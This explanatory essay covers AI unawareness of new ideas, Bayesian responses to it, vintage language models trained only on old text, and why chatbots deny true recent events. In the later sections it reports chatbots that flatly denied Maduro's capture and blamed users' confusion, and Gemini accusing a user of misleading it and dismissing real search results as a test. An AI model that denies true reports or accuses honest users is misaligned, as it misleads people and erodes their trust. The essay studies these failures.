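In May 2022 the price of a stablecoin called TerraUSD fell far below one dollar. Suppose the newspaper reader of 1990 hears only that a privately issued coin, meant to be worth a dollar, now sells for 80 cents. Asked why, the reader gives three explanations:

- The issuer has decided to devalue the coin (probability 0.5).
- The issuer has lost money on the investments that back it (0.3).
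- Somebody has stolen part of the backing (0.2).

The reader is unsure which explanation is right but assumes that one of them is, because the probabilities add up to 1. In fact, TerraUSD relied mainly on a rule, carried out by software, that let anyone swap a TerraUSD coin for a dollar's worth of Luna, a second cryptocurrency. When people lost confidence in both, Luna's price collapsed and the rule could no longer support TerraUSD. "Unawareness" here means that the reader never thought of this explanation, as opposed to considering it and finding it unlikely.

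Evidence can make people more confident of a false explanation when they have never thought of the true one. Suppose someone considers only theft, a bad investment and devaluation as explanations for a financial loss, and gives devaluation a probability of 0.5. An auditor then reports that nobody stole anything and that no investment lost money. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, sets the new probability of B after learning A to P(A and B) / P(A), so the probability of devaluation rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.5, or 1. If the real cause was something else, the person has followed the rule correctly and become certain of a false explanation.

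A model that lacks a concept can make the same mistake, and readers can't detect it from the probabilities the model gives. A model that answers "Probably a devaluation, 50%" is expressing doubt only about which of the listed explanations is correct, and its estimate doesn't allow for the possibility that none of them is.

### Leaving room for "something else"

The obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. If the reader gives it a probability of 0.2, the other three fall to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The reader can later move some of the catch-all's probability to the Luna explanation, and no longer becomes certain of devaluation when the other two explanations fail. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed something like this in 1970.

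A catch-all hypothesis makes no definite predictions. To learn from the audit, the reader needs to know how probable a clean report would be under each hypothesis. If the truth is "something else", that probability depends entirely on what the something else is. Steele and Stefánsson raise a related objection, that "everything not on my list" seems to make sense only to someone with some grasp of the full range of possibilities, and an unaware person lacks that grasp. They concede that people hold beliefs about many vague propositions, but they see no good argument that rationality requires a catch-all. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that the case against catch-alls fails and that becoming aware of something means learning to draw finer distinctions among possibilities.

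Someone who uses a catch-all still has to decide how much probability to give it. One approach, which Steele and Stefánsson attribute to the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, is to base it on how often one's past lists of possibilities were incomplete.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the idea that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too, so outperforming all known rivals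 is weaker evidence for a theory than it seems.

Stanford has to infer that unconceived alternatives exist from past failures to think of them. A common reply is that science now employs far more people, who search far more systematically, so the failures of a few Victorians may not tell us much about current theories. That reply does not apply to a language model judging recent events, because the alternatives it has never conceived are the ones people have thought of since its training. The probability a model should reserve for them depends on the subject. It should be very low for arithmetic and much higher for the reasons a new kind of financial product might fail. A user can ask a model to include "something else" in its list of explanations, but the probability it gives will be only as accurate as its estimate of how likely it is to have missed an explanation.

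### Adding a possibility to the list

Suppose somebody now tells the reader about coins that depend on a second coin, and the reader gives this explanation a probability of 0.25. The probabilities of the other three explanations must then fall to a total of 0.75. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed reducing them all in the same proportion, so that the old explanations keep their odds relative to one another. Each old probability is therefore multiplied by 0.75.

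| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer devalued the coin | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The investments lost money | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Somebody stole the backing | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| The second coin collapsed | not considered | 0.25 |

Devaluation is still five-thirds as likely as bad investments. The word "reverse" fits because the rule does the opposite of ordinary learning. If the reader later rules out the second coin, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.75 restores them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

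The rule doesn't determine the 0.25, because many different sets of new probabilities satisfy it. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum point this out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021) and add an assumption to narrow the choice. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their own theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, which brings back something like the catch-all.

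### When the old odds should change

Keeping the old odds is reasonable if the new possibility has no bearing on them, but it often does. A reader who learns that software can set a coin's exchange rate should realise that perhaps nobody could have devalued it. The first explanation should then lose more probability than the other two.

In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. If you had thought an affair four times as likely as an innocent friendship, you could now rationally consider the two explanations about equally likely.

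They take another example from physics. Before Albert Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. The theory gave them a new reason to think it doesn't, and so changed the relative probability of two answers they already understood.

A defender of the rule could say that learning happens in two steps. First the new possibility joins the list and the odds between the old ones stay the same, then a further change of mind alters those odds. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because no new evidence arrives between the steps to explain the second one. They accept the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old ones.

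*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents a harder problem: two cases have the same form but call for different responses. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you think has a lion on its tails side, and you learn that some such coins show Stonehenge instead. The "after" figures below are one reasonable response to each case.

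| Singer | Before | After | Coin lands showing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion (tails) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 | Stonehenge (tails) | not considered | 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the coin, heads and tails have to stay equally likely, so the whole 0.2 comes out of the lion's probability. The two examples had the same probabilities before the new possibility appeared. Mahtani concludes that no formal rule about the old probabilities can give the right answer in both cases.

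Several replies try to keep part of the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that a person should first work out how the new possibility relates to the old ones and only then assign probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone even slightly less than fully confident in the old probabilities may seem to break the rule, and proposes an extension that also lets that person drop them altogether. On either view, a user who points out an explanation the model missed can't just scale down the model's earlier probabilities. The model has to judge the whole case again, and to do this well it has to take into account how the new explanation bears on the old ones.

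Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes even to possibilities they have never considered, and that these attitudes show in how surprised they would be to learn of them. Hearing that the flat has another tenant would astonish you if you had visited for years, but not if this was your first stay in what looks like shared housing. She doesn't extend this account to radically new concepts, where people may have no earlier attitude.

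Researchers can compute how surprising any text is to a language model, because the model gives some probability, however small, to every possible piece of text, including a correct account of why TerraUSD failed. A model is therefore never unaware of a possibility in the sense of giving its description zero probability. However, it may have no tendency to raise the possibility, or may be unable to reason with it once someone else has raised it.

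### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Premise 4 of the argument for distrust is hard to test because only someone who has the new concept can tell whether the old one leads to the wrong judgment. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, remove this difficulty. If that date is 1930, for example, researchers today have the concepts that appeared later and can look up when each one appeared.

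Göttlich, Loibner and Voth developed one such family, Ranke-4B, at the University of Zurich. Its models have four billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, the developers report that models like these reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of their period more reliably than modern models do, but give no figures.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, released in April. The developers trained its 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

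In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913. Most developers use modern models to help train a vintage model to answer questions, which risks introducing modern ideas. Levine and colleagues, for example, had Claude grade Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of Talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list of common function words, came from a source document written before 1914.

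### Measuring surprise

Surprise, like perplexity, comes from the probabilities a model gives to the successive fragments of a text. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, one with probability 1/8 carries three, and in general the surprise is −log₂ of the probability. Adding up the bits and dividing by the length of the text gives

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(fragment i | the fragments before it),

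where B is the number of bytes, roughly one per letter or space in English. Perplexity uses the same sum but averages over fragments. Dividing by bytes makes the scores of different models easier to compare, because their tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of fragments.

If a vintage model gives the five words of the 20-byte text "Men walk on the moon" probabilities of 1/256, 1/64, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/512, the total surprise is 8 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 9 = 26 bits, or 1.3 bits per byte. If a modern model differs only in giving "moon" a probability of 1/4, the total is 19 bits, or 0.95 bits per byte.

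Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after 1930, was especially high for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models with Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The table gives each model's average surprise, in bits per byte, at events from before and after its cutoff.

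| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

Every model's surprise was higher for later events. For a 100-byte description, Talkie's surprise was on average about 47 bits higher, and each bit halves the probability. Llama's score for later events is based on only 38 of them. Over the whole period, Llama's surprise stayed fairly flat and fell slightly for recent decades, so the rise in the vintage models doesn't just mean that recent events are harder to predict. The vintage models' surprise also starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, much as modern models' knowledge becomes sparser before their stated cutoff dates.

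### What surprise leaves out

These results show that the cutoffs affected the models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can understand or judge what came later.

Part of the surprise comes from names and dates. Luo and colleagues scored the year along with each description. A model trained only on text from before 1914 will assign "1969" a low probability as the date of any event, even one that involves only familiar concepts.

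Wording matters too, as Luo and colleagues showed with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed every question that required knowledge or culture from after 1800, then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining questions in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

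| Model | All questions | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference to most models, but rewriting the questions helped TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 and hurt the modern model badly. So a vintage model can do poorly on a modern question partly because of how the question is phrased. The test can't rule out an effect of topic, since many things introduced after 1800 were familiar well before 1913.

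Talkie's surprise score levels off even as computers and the internet enter the descriptions. If the score measured how far an event lies from the model's concepts, one might expect it to keep rising. Perhaps it mostly reflects unfamiliar names and phrases, which are about as common in descriptions from 1965 as in those from 2005.

A model can also fail to predict an event even when it has the relevant concept. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked about a second world war, answered that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away," then named possible flashpoints, including China and Japan. Talkie had the concept of a world war but treated another one as unlikely, so this is a case of uncertainty rather than unawareness.

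Conversely, models often misinterpret old words used in new senses, even though the words are fairly predictable to them. A plain description of a stablecoin might likewise be very predictable to a vintage model, yet the model might still respond with a question about the central bank.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, also shows that a model's ranking can depend on whether it is tested on the probabilities it gives to answers or on the answers it writes. When the test was which answers each model gave the highest probability, Talkie scored better than its modern twin and better than a modern model with more than five times as many weights. But when the models had to write their own answers, vintage models could not match commercial ones.

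### Teaching Talkie to program

Levine and colleagues gave Talkie and other vintage models problems from HumanEval, a test of programming in Python. This came closer to testing whether a model can use an idea from after its cutoff. Neither Python nor digital computers existed in 1930. The prompt contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

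The vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, but the larger ones did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. The most impressive solution involved a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. Given the program that encodes a message, the model wrote the one that decodes it by copying the first program and changing a plus sign to a minus.

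The developers suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions, meaning operations that undo each other. Perhaps it does, but people had used ciphers of this kind since ancient Rome, and any arithmetic book from before 1931 explains that subtraction undoes addition. The model mainly lacked the notation, which is closer to lacking a word than to lacking a concept. It also had 100 attempts, so it could have found a one-character change by luck. A better test would require an idea specific to programming, such as a function that calls itself, in a problem unlike any of the examples.

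Levine and colleagues also propose a test, not yet run, of whether a vintage model could come up with later inventions unaided. Their candidates include Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested testing whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity. This would test unawareness directly, because the experimenters know that the missing idea exists and when people first had it.

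### Leaks and weak models

A vintage model is useful as a test only if its training text ends at the cutoff, which is hard to ensure. Old books get new prefaces, and libraries record wrong dates. An earlier version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

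TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this answer to a series of government reports on minerals that began in 1882. Their filter relied on the year a series started, so it let in volumes published long after 1913.

To see how common such leaks are, they asked each vintage model about 1,744 of their events. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and a true detail that wasn't in the question.

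| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Under a looser standard that ignored the year, Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the later events and TypewriterLM of 0.6%. Leaks therefore seem rare, but the test can catch only what a model can recall. Luo and colleagues also point out that the test would miss subtler leaks, such as later social values.

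A bigger problem, shown in the middle column, is that TypewriterLM fails on about 94% of events from its own period, so its failure to make sense of a later invention would prove very little. The Decoder reports that Talkie predicted steamships would carry passengers between London and New York in ten days in 2026, but the liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. A well-informed person of 1930 would have done better, so this answer reflects Talkie's limits more than those of its period.

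Models trained on old text perform worse partly because the text is poor. Everything printed before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, usually by software that makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. These errors complicate the comparison between Talkie and its modern twin. Talkie does worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. Its developers suspect that bad transcriptions and a different mix of subjects account for the rest.

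Researchers could distinguish errors caused by a missing concept from those caused by general weakness by comparing a model's judgments of inventions from just before and just after its training cutoff, using plain descriptions of equal length. A drop in accuracy at the cutoff would be hard to attribute to bad transcriptions. None of the results reported for Talkie or TypewriterLM comes from a test like this.

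### Why telling a modern model to forget is a poorer test

It would be much easier to instruct a capable modern model to answer as if it knew nothing from after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using questions about facts, about words whose meanings had changed, and about outcomes that depend on later events the question doesn't mention. The table shows how often each model kept to its pretended cutoff under a plain instruction. For the third kind of question, this meant choosing the answer that would be right without knowledge of the later events.

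| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Indirect effects of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 69% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 67% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 67% | 62% |

All three did worst on indirect effects. For example, a model that is supposed to use no information from after 2019 may predict a bad 2020 for cruise lines without mentioning the pandemic. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its success on these questions from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up more of the information it was supposed to ignore. Having it restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the figure to 66%.

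In another test, Asai and colleagues gave Llama the names of 900 historical events, along with pretended knowledge cutoffs up to nine years before the events, and asked whether each event had ever occurred. The right answer was "no". To give that answer for the right reason, the model has to know when the event happened, so even a perfect score would depend on the knowledge it is pretending not to have. Someone who had never heard of the event could say only that the name was unfamiliar.

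Concepts are probably harder to set aside than facts, because they affect which features of a case seem worth mentioning. Göttlich and colleagues compare modern models to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot "un-know" the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight. Zyskind's results on research ideas from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this. A modern model can imitate someone who has never heard of a stablecoin, and may well produce the question about the central bank. But asking it would be a deliberate mistake, so it wouldn't show what a model without the concept would do.

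## Why models reject true reports of recent events

Unlike vintage models, which lack most of the concepts they would need to judge the present, a current model asked about last week's news usually lacks only a fact, which the prompt can supply. Even so, chatbots sometimes deny that a real event happened, and at least one kept doing so after a user offered proof.

### The capture of Maduro

US forces seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife early on January 3, 2026, and flew them to New York, according to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026). Hours later *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid, and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported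 the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It suggested any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. He adds that ChatGPT went on to blame the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media.

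The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but this can't fully explain its answer. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches.

A failure to search explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the event. It could have answered that its information stopped in 2024 and included no such raid. Perplexity gave a date for its information, which CJR concedes made the answer technically accurate. But Perplexity also told the user that the story was probably false, with no recent information to support that.

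### Gemini 3 and the wrong year

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025, and told it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model insisted it was 2024, dismissed his repeated attempts to prove otherwise and suggested he was deliberately misleading it. Its training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

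This case is more worrying than ChatGPT's because Karpathy had supplied the missing fact and Gemini rejected it. The rejection is partly defensible, since a user can make up anything he types into a chat but can't easily fake the model's own search results.

However, Gemini has also treated its own search results as suspect. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Gemini 3.0 Pro answered questions in February 2026. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as the leader of the Department of War, but in its written reasoning it called the search results a red flag because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional. After a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the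 results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it.

These cases are anecdotes about particular versions of particular products. People share them because they are funny or alarming, and have little reason to post a screenshot of a chatbot accepting the news. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions that other users replied to Karpathy with similar stories, some about the names of political leaders. A personal blog post, Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, reproduces a complaint from April 2026 that ChatGPT kept denying that Mamdani, sworn in on January 1, was a mayor. These stories show that denials happen, but not how often. According to the LessWrong post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

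*RealFactBench* (2025) provides more systematic evidence of a broader problem. It found that models were much less accurate at fact-checking claims from after their training than claims from before 2024. But accuracy also falls when models accept false claims, so the decline doesn't measure how often they reject true ones.

### When a missing memory counts as evidence

If a friend told you that an earthquake destroyed Lisbon in 2015, you would be right to doubt it, because you would surely have heard. But if the friend said it happened an hour ago, while you were asleep, not having heard would be no reason to doubt it. A model that doubts recent events because it hasn't heard of them will reject true reports, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large this mistake can be.

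In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if it happened) / P(evidence if it didn't).

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the capture of a particular president has prior odds of 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. The model then sees news reports that are 1,000 times more likely if the capture happened than if it didn't. The odds become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%.

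The model then updates on having no memory of the capture. If the capture had happened well before the training cutoff, the training text would have contained thousands of articles about it, so the chance of having no memory of it might be 1%. If it never happened, the chance is about 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.01, which lowers the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

A model would have no memory of an event after its cutoff, whether or not the event happened. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%. Models know less about the last months before their cutoff, so the ratio for events in those months lies between 1 and its value for older events. The table uses 0.5 for these months.

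| Evidence the model counts | Odds | Probability that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The reports | 1,000 to 999 | about 50% |
| The reports and no memory of an event well before the cutoff | 10 to 999 | about 1% |
| The reports and no memory of an event just before the cutoff | 500 to 999 | about 33% |
| The reports and no memory of an event after the cutoff | 1,000 to 999 | about 50% |

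A probability of 50% is a reason to look for more evidence. One more independent report with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to 99%. Ten newspapers that reprint the same agency story add much less, because one mistake by the agency would explain them all.

*Wired* gave the chatbots only a question, which is much weaker evidence than reports of the event. If people are 20 times more likely to ask such a question when the event has happened, the probability that it happened is still only 2%. So a chatbot that hadn't searched could reasonably have judged the capture unlikely, even if it made no mistake about its memory. But it wasn't justified in saying flatly "That didn't happen", especially about a period its training data didn't cover.

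Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation. A mistake of this kind would produce the replies *Wired* received, but so would other mistakes.

### Training to resist false premises

People sometimes ask questions that assume something untrue, and a model that accepts the assumption will invent an answer. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to object to false premises. But if every strange premise in the training examples is false, the model may learn to reject strange premises that are true. Similarly, tests that use only invented terms could teach it to deny that real products exist.

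Perplexity's reply began by rejecting the premise of the question, which fits this explanation. A company spokesman told *Wired* that the system spent less computation on the question because it had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. One reader of the LessWrong post wonders whether Gemini's suspicion is a side effect of training against prompt injection. In these attacks, someone plants text to take control of a model, often by describing a bizarre situation.

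This evidence is circumstantial. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of one model, one with such examples and one without, and then show both true but surprising news.

### Assumptions about today's date

To know whether a missing memory matters, a model has to know whether the event came before or after its cutoff. A model that thinks the year is 2024 will assume it should have heard of most events people mention. Suppose it is 90% sure that an event falls within the period it knows. The likelihood ratio for its missing memory is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which lowers the probability that the report is true from 50% to about 10%.

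A model that wrongly assumes it is 2024 also has reason to reject an article dated 2026 as a fake in itself, however plausible its contents. This would explain why Gemini called search results satire even when they were about something as ordinary as who runs a government department.

Experiments in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that models have two separate notions of the present. One appears in the verb tenses they predict. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", but if the year is late enough, it predicts "is" or "will". The researchers looked for the first year where present and future verbs were more probable than past ones. Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, that year was on average about ten months from the training cutoff.

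The other notion is the year a model gives when asked. Models learn this mainly from the example conversations that turn them into assistants. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, the resulting model gave the year as 2223.

Developers can state the current date in the system prompt, but a model may then name the right year and still use verb tenses that don't match it. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to read the year from its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. The model named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the 12 models tested this way, Qwen3.5-27B did best on tenses, at 53%.

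This finding has limited relevance to why models deny news. The stated years ran from 1900 to 2250, so most were far from the present, and the small model's tenses did match when the stated year was 2029. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from judging whether a report is true. But the finding does show that a model can state the date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect an earlier year.

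Users' reports suggest that how a model handles recent dates and events depends heavily on the product it runs in. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer app but said it was May 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Another attributed the difference to the app's tools. A third had got the model to accept that his messages came from the future. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user complained that a Gemini coding agent had made up links about a war, while the ordinary chatbot found real ones.

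### Suspicion of a test

Gemini's prompt in the LessWrong example gave the date as February 12, 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence that someone was testing it. Giving a model the correct date doesn't help if the model treats the date as part of a test.

Suspicion of this kind can distort a model's estimate as much as the mistake about memory. Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance to being in a test that shows convincing reports whether or not the event happened. The chance of seeing such reports if the event didn't happen then rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The likelihood ratio of the reports drops from 1,000 to about 10, and the probability of the event is again only 1%. More reports hardly help, because a tester could have invented those too.

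The suspicion has some basis, because researchers do show models invented news to see how they respond. But when millions of people use a model, almost all their questions are probably genuine, and little is lost by answering as if they all were. Gemini seems to have done this in most of the LessWrong examples, though with a lot of wasted reasoning. In one passage, its reasoning included a plan to treat the search results as "current reality" and add a disclaimer only if necessary.

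### Improbable events and impossible ones

A model may deny a surprising event because it can't distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models represent this difference. They used four kinds of sentences: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). The words in the last example don't describe a situation.

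The researchers took pairs of sentences from two of these categories and recorded the list of numbers inside the model at each sentence's full stop. They subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction in the model's internal space, for example from improbable to impossible. To sort a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

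In models with at least two billion weights, this method sorted sentences at least as well as using the probability the model gave to each sentence, and sometimes far better. For instance, 5% of people thought that someone could "clean a cloud"; the estimate based on directions inside Gemma-2-9B was 9%, while the one based on sentence probability was 57%. The distinction between improbable and impossible appeared last, both as models got larger and as training went on.

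This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's denial came from confusing the two. Lepori and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion weights, and the larger ones already represented the distinction to some degree. Their impossible events also mostly broke laws of nature, such as those of physics, which no military raid does. ChatGPT's training data presumably also covered the capture of Noriega in 1990. A model may fail to use a distinction that it represents internally, but a wrong date or a misread memory is a simpler explanation.

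### When a text contradicts what a model remembers

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's stored knowledge and its context. According to the summary in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), *ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these conflicts by testing whether false text overrides a model's correct answer and whether true text corrects a wrong one. It also examined how the model's choice related to how much the text had been altered and how confident the model was in its own answer. If models are more likely to reject text that departs further from their stored knowledge, they will be most likely to reject true reports of the most surprising events.

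In later experiments, models usually accepted text that contradicted what they had learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single contradicting source at least 94% of the time, whether their certainty was high or low. The paper also cites earlier findings that fluent contrary text persuades models, while a clumsily substituted name signals that something is wrong. These results don't contradict the *Wired* test, because ChatGPT had no article to follow in that test.

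Models can also handle information they disbelieve if they don't have to judge it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn true and false database entries into sentences. The main grader, Kimi K3, rated the sentences about false entries only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, although another grader found a gap three to four times as large. A model that denies an event may therefore still summarise an article about it competently.

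For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. With a search tool, seven model configurations correctly answered 86–95% of the plain questions they didn't decline.

The researchers then checked how much of the remaining trouble came from difficulty finding the right page. They gave three models outdated claims that named a footballer's old club and asked whether each claim was accurate. The table shows how often each model said yes.

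| Model | Had to find the page through search | Had the page in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the correct page in the prompt nearly eliminated the error for the two larger models, but the smallest still judged the old club to be correct about one time in six.

Walters and colleagues examined these failures by tracking how probable each of the two clubs was across the models' layers, the successive stages of computation that produce an answer. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club was more probable partway through, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. In gemma-4-31b, the old club was more probable from early on. Even in failures, the page usually raised the new club's probability, but it didn't lower the old club's enough.

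This part of the study can't show that the model rejected the page because of its training alone. The prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with a false statement in the context as well as with what the model had learned in training. The method also records how support for each answer changes but doesn't test what causes the change.

Transfers and new chief executives are common, so their prior odds are much higher than those of a president's capture. The experiments therefore support putting an article in the prompt to inform a model of ordinary changes, but they provide much weaker evidence that this works for events the model rates as very improbable.

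### What it costs to believe every report

Training a model to believe whatever it reads would stop these denials, but the model would then believe false reports too. On the day of Maduro's capture, a Facebook post with a fake picture of it got 14,000 shares. PolitiFact found that the picture carried an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* lists other hoaxes that European broadcasters had investigated, including false footage of the attacks. A model that believed everything would have accepted the fake pictures along with the true reports of the raid. It would also have been a mistake for a model to conclude from the fake pictures that the raid was invented.

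Lai and Huang measured this trade-off with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two passages of similar length and in the same style, one supporting the true answer and the other a false one. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer after reading the true passage and the false answer after reading the false passage. The prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge.

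| Model | Events before the cutoff (true / false) | Events after the cutoff (true / false) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% / 43% | 87% / 92% |
| o4-mini | 86% / 34% | 86% / 81% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% / 82% | 87% / 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% / 81% | 82% / 89% |
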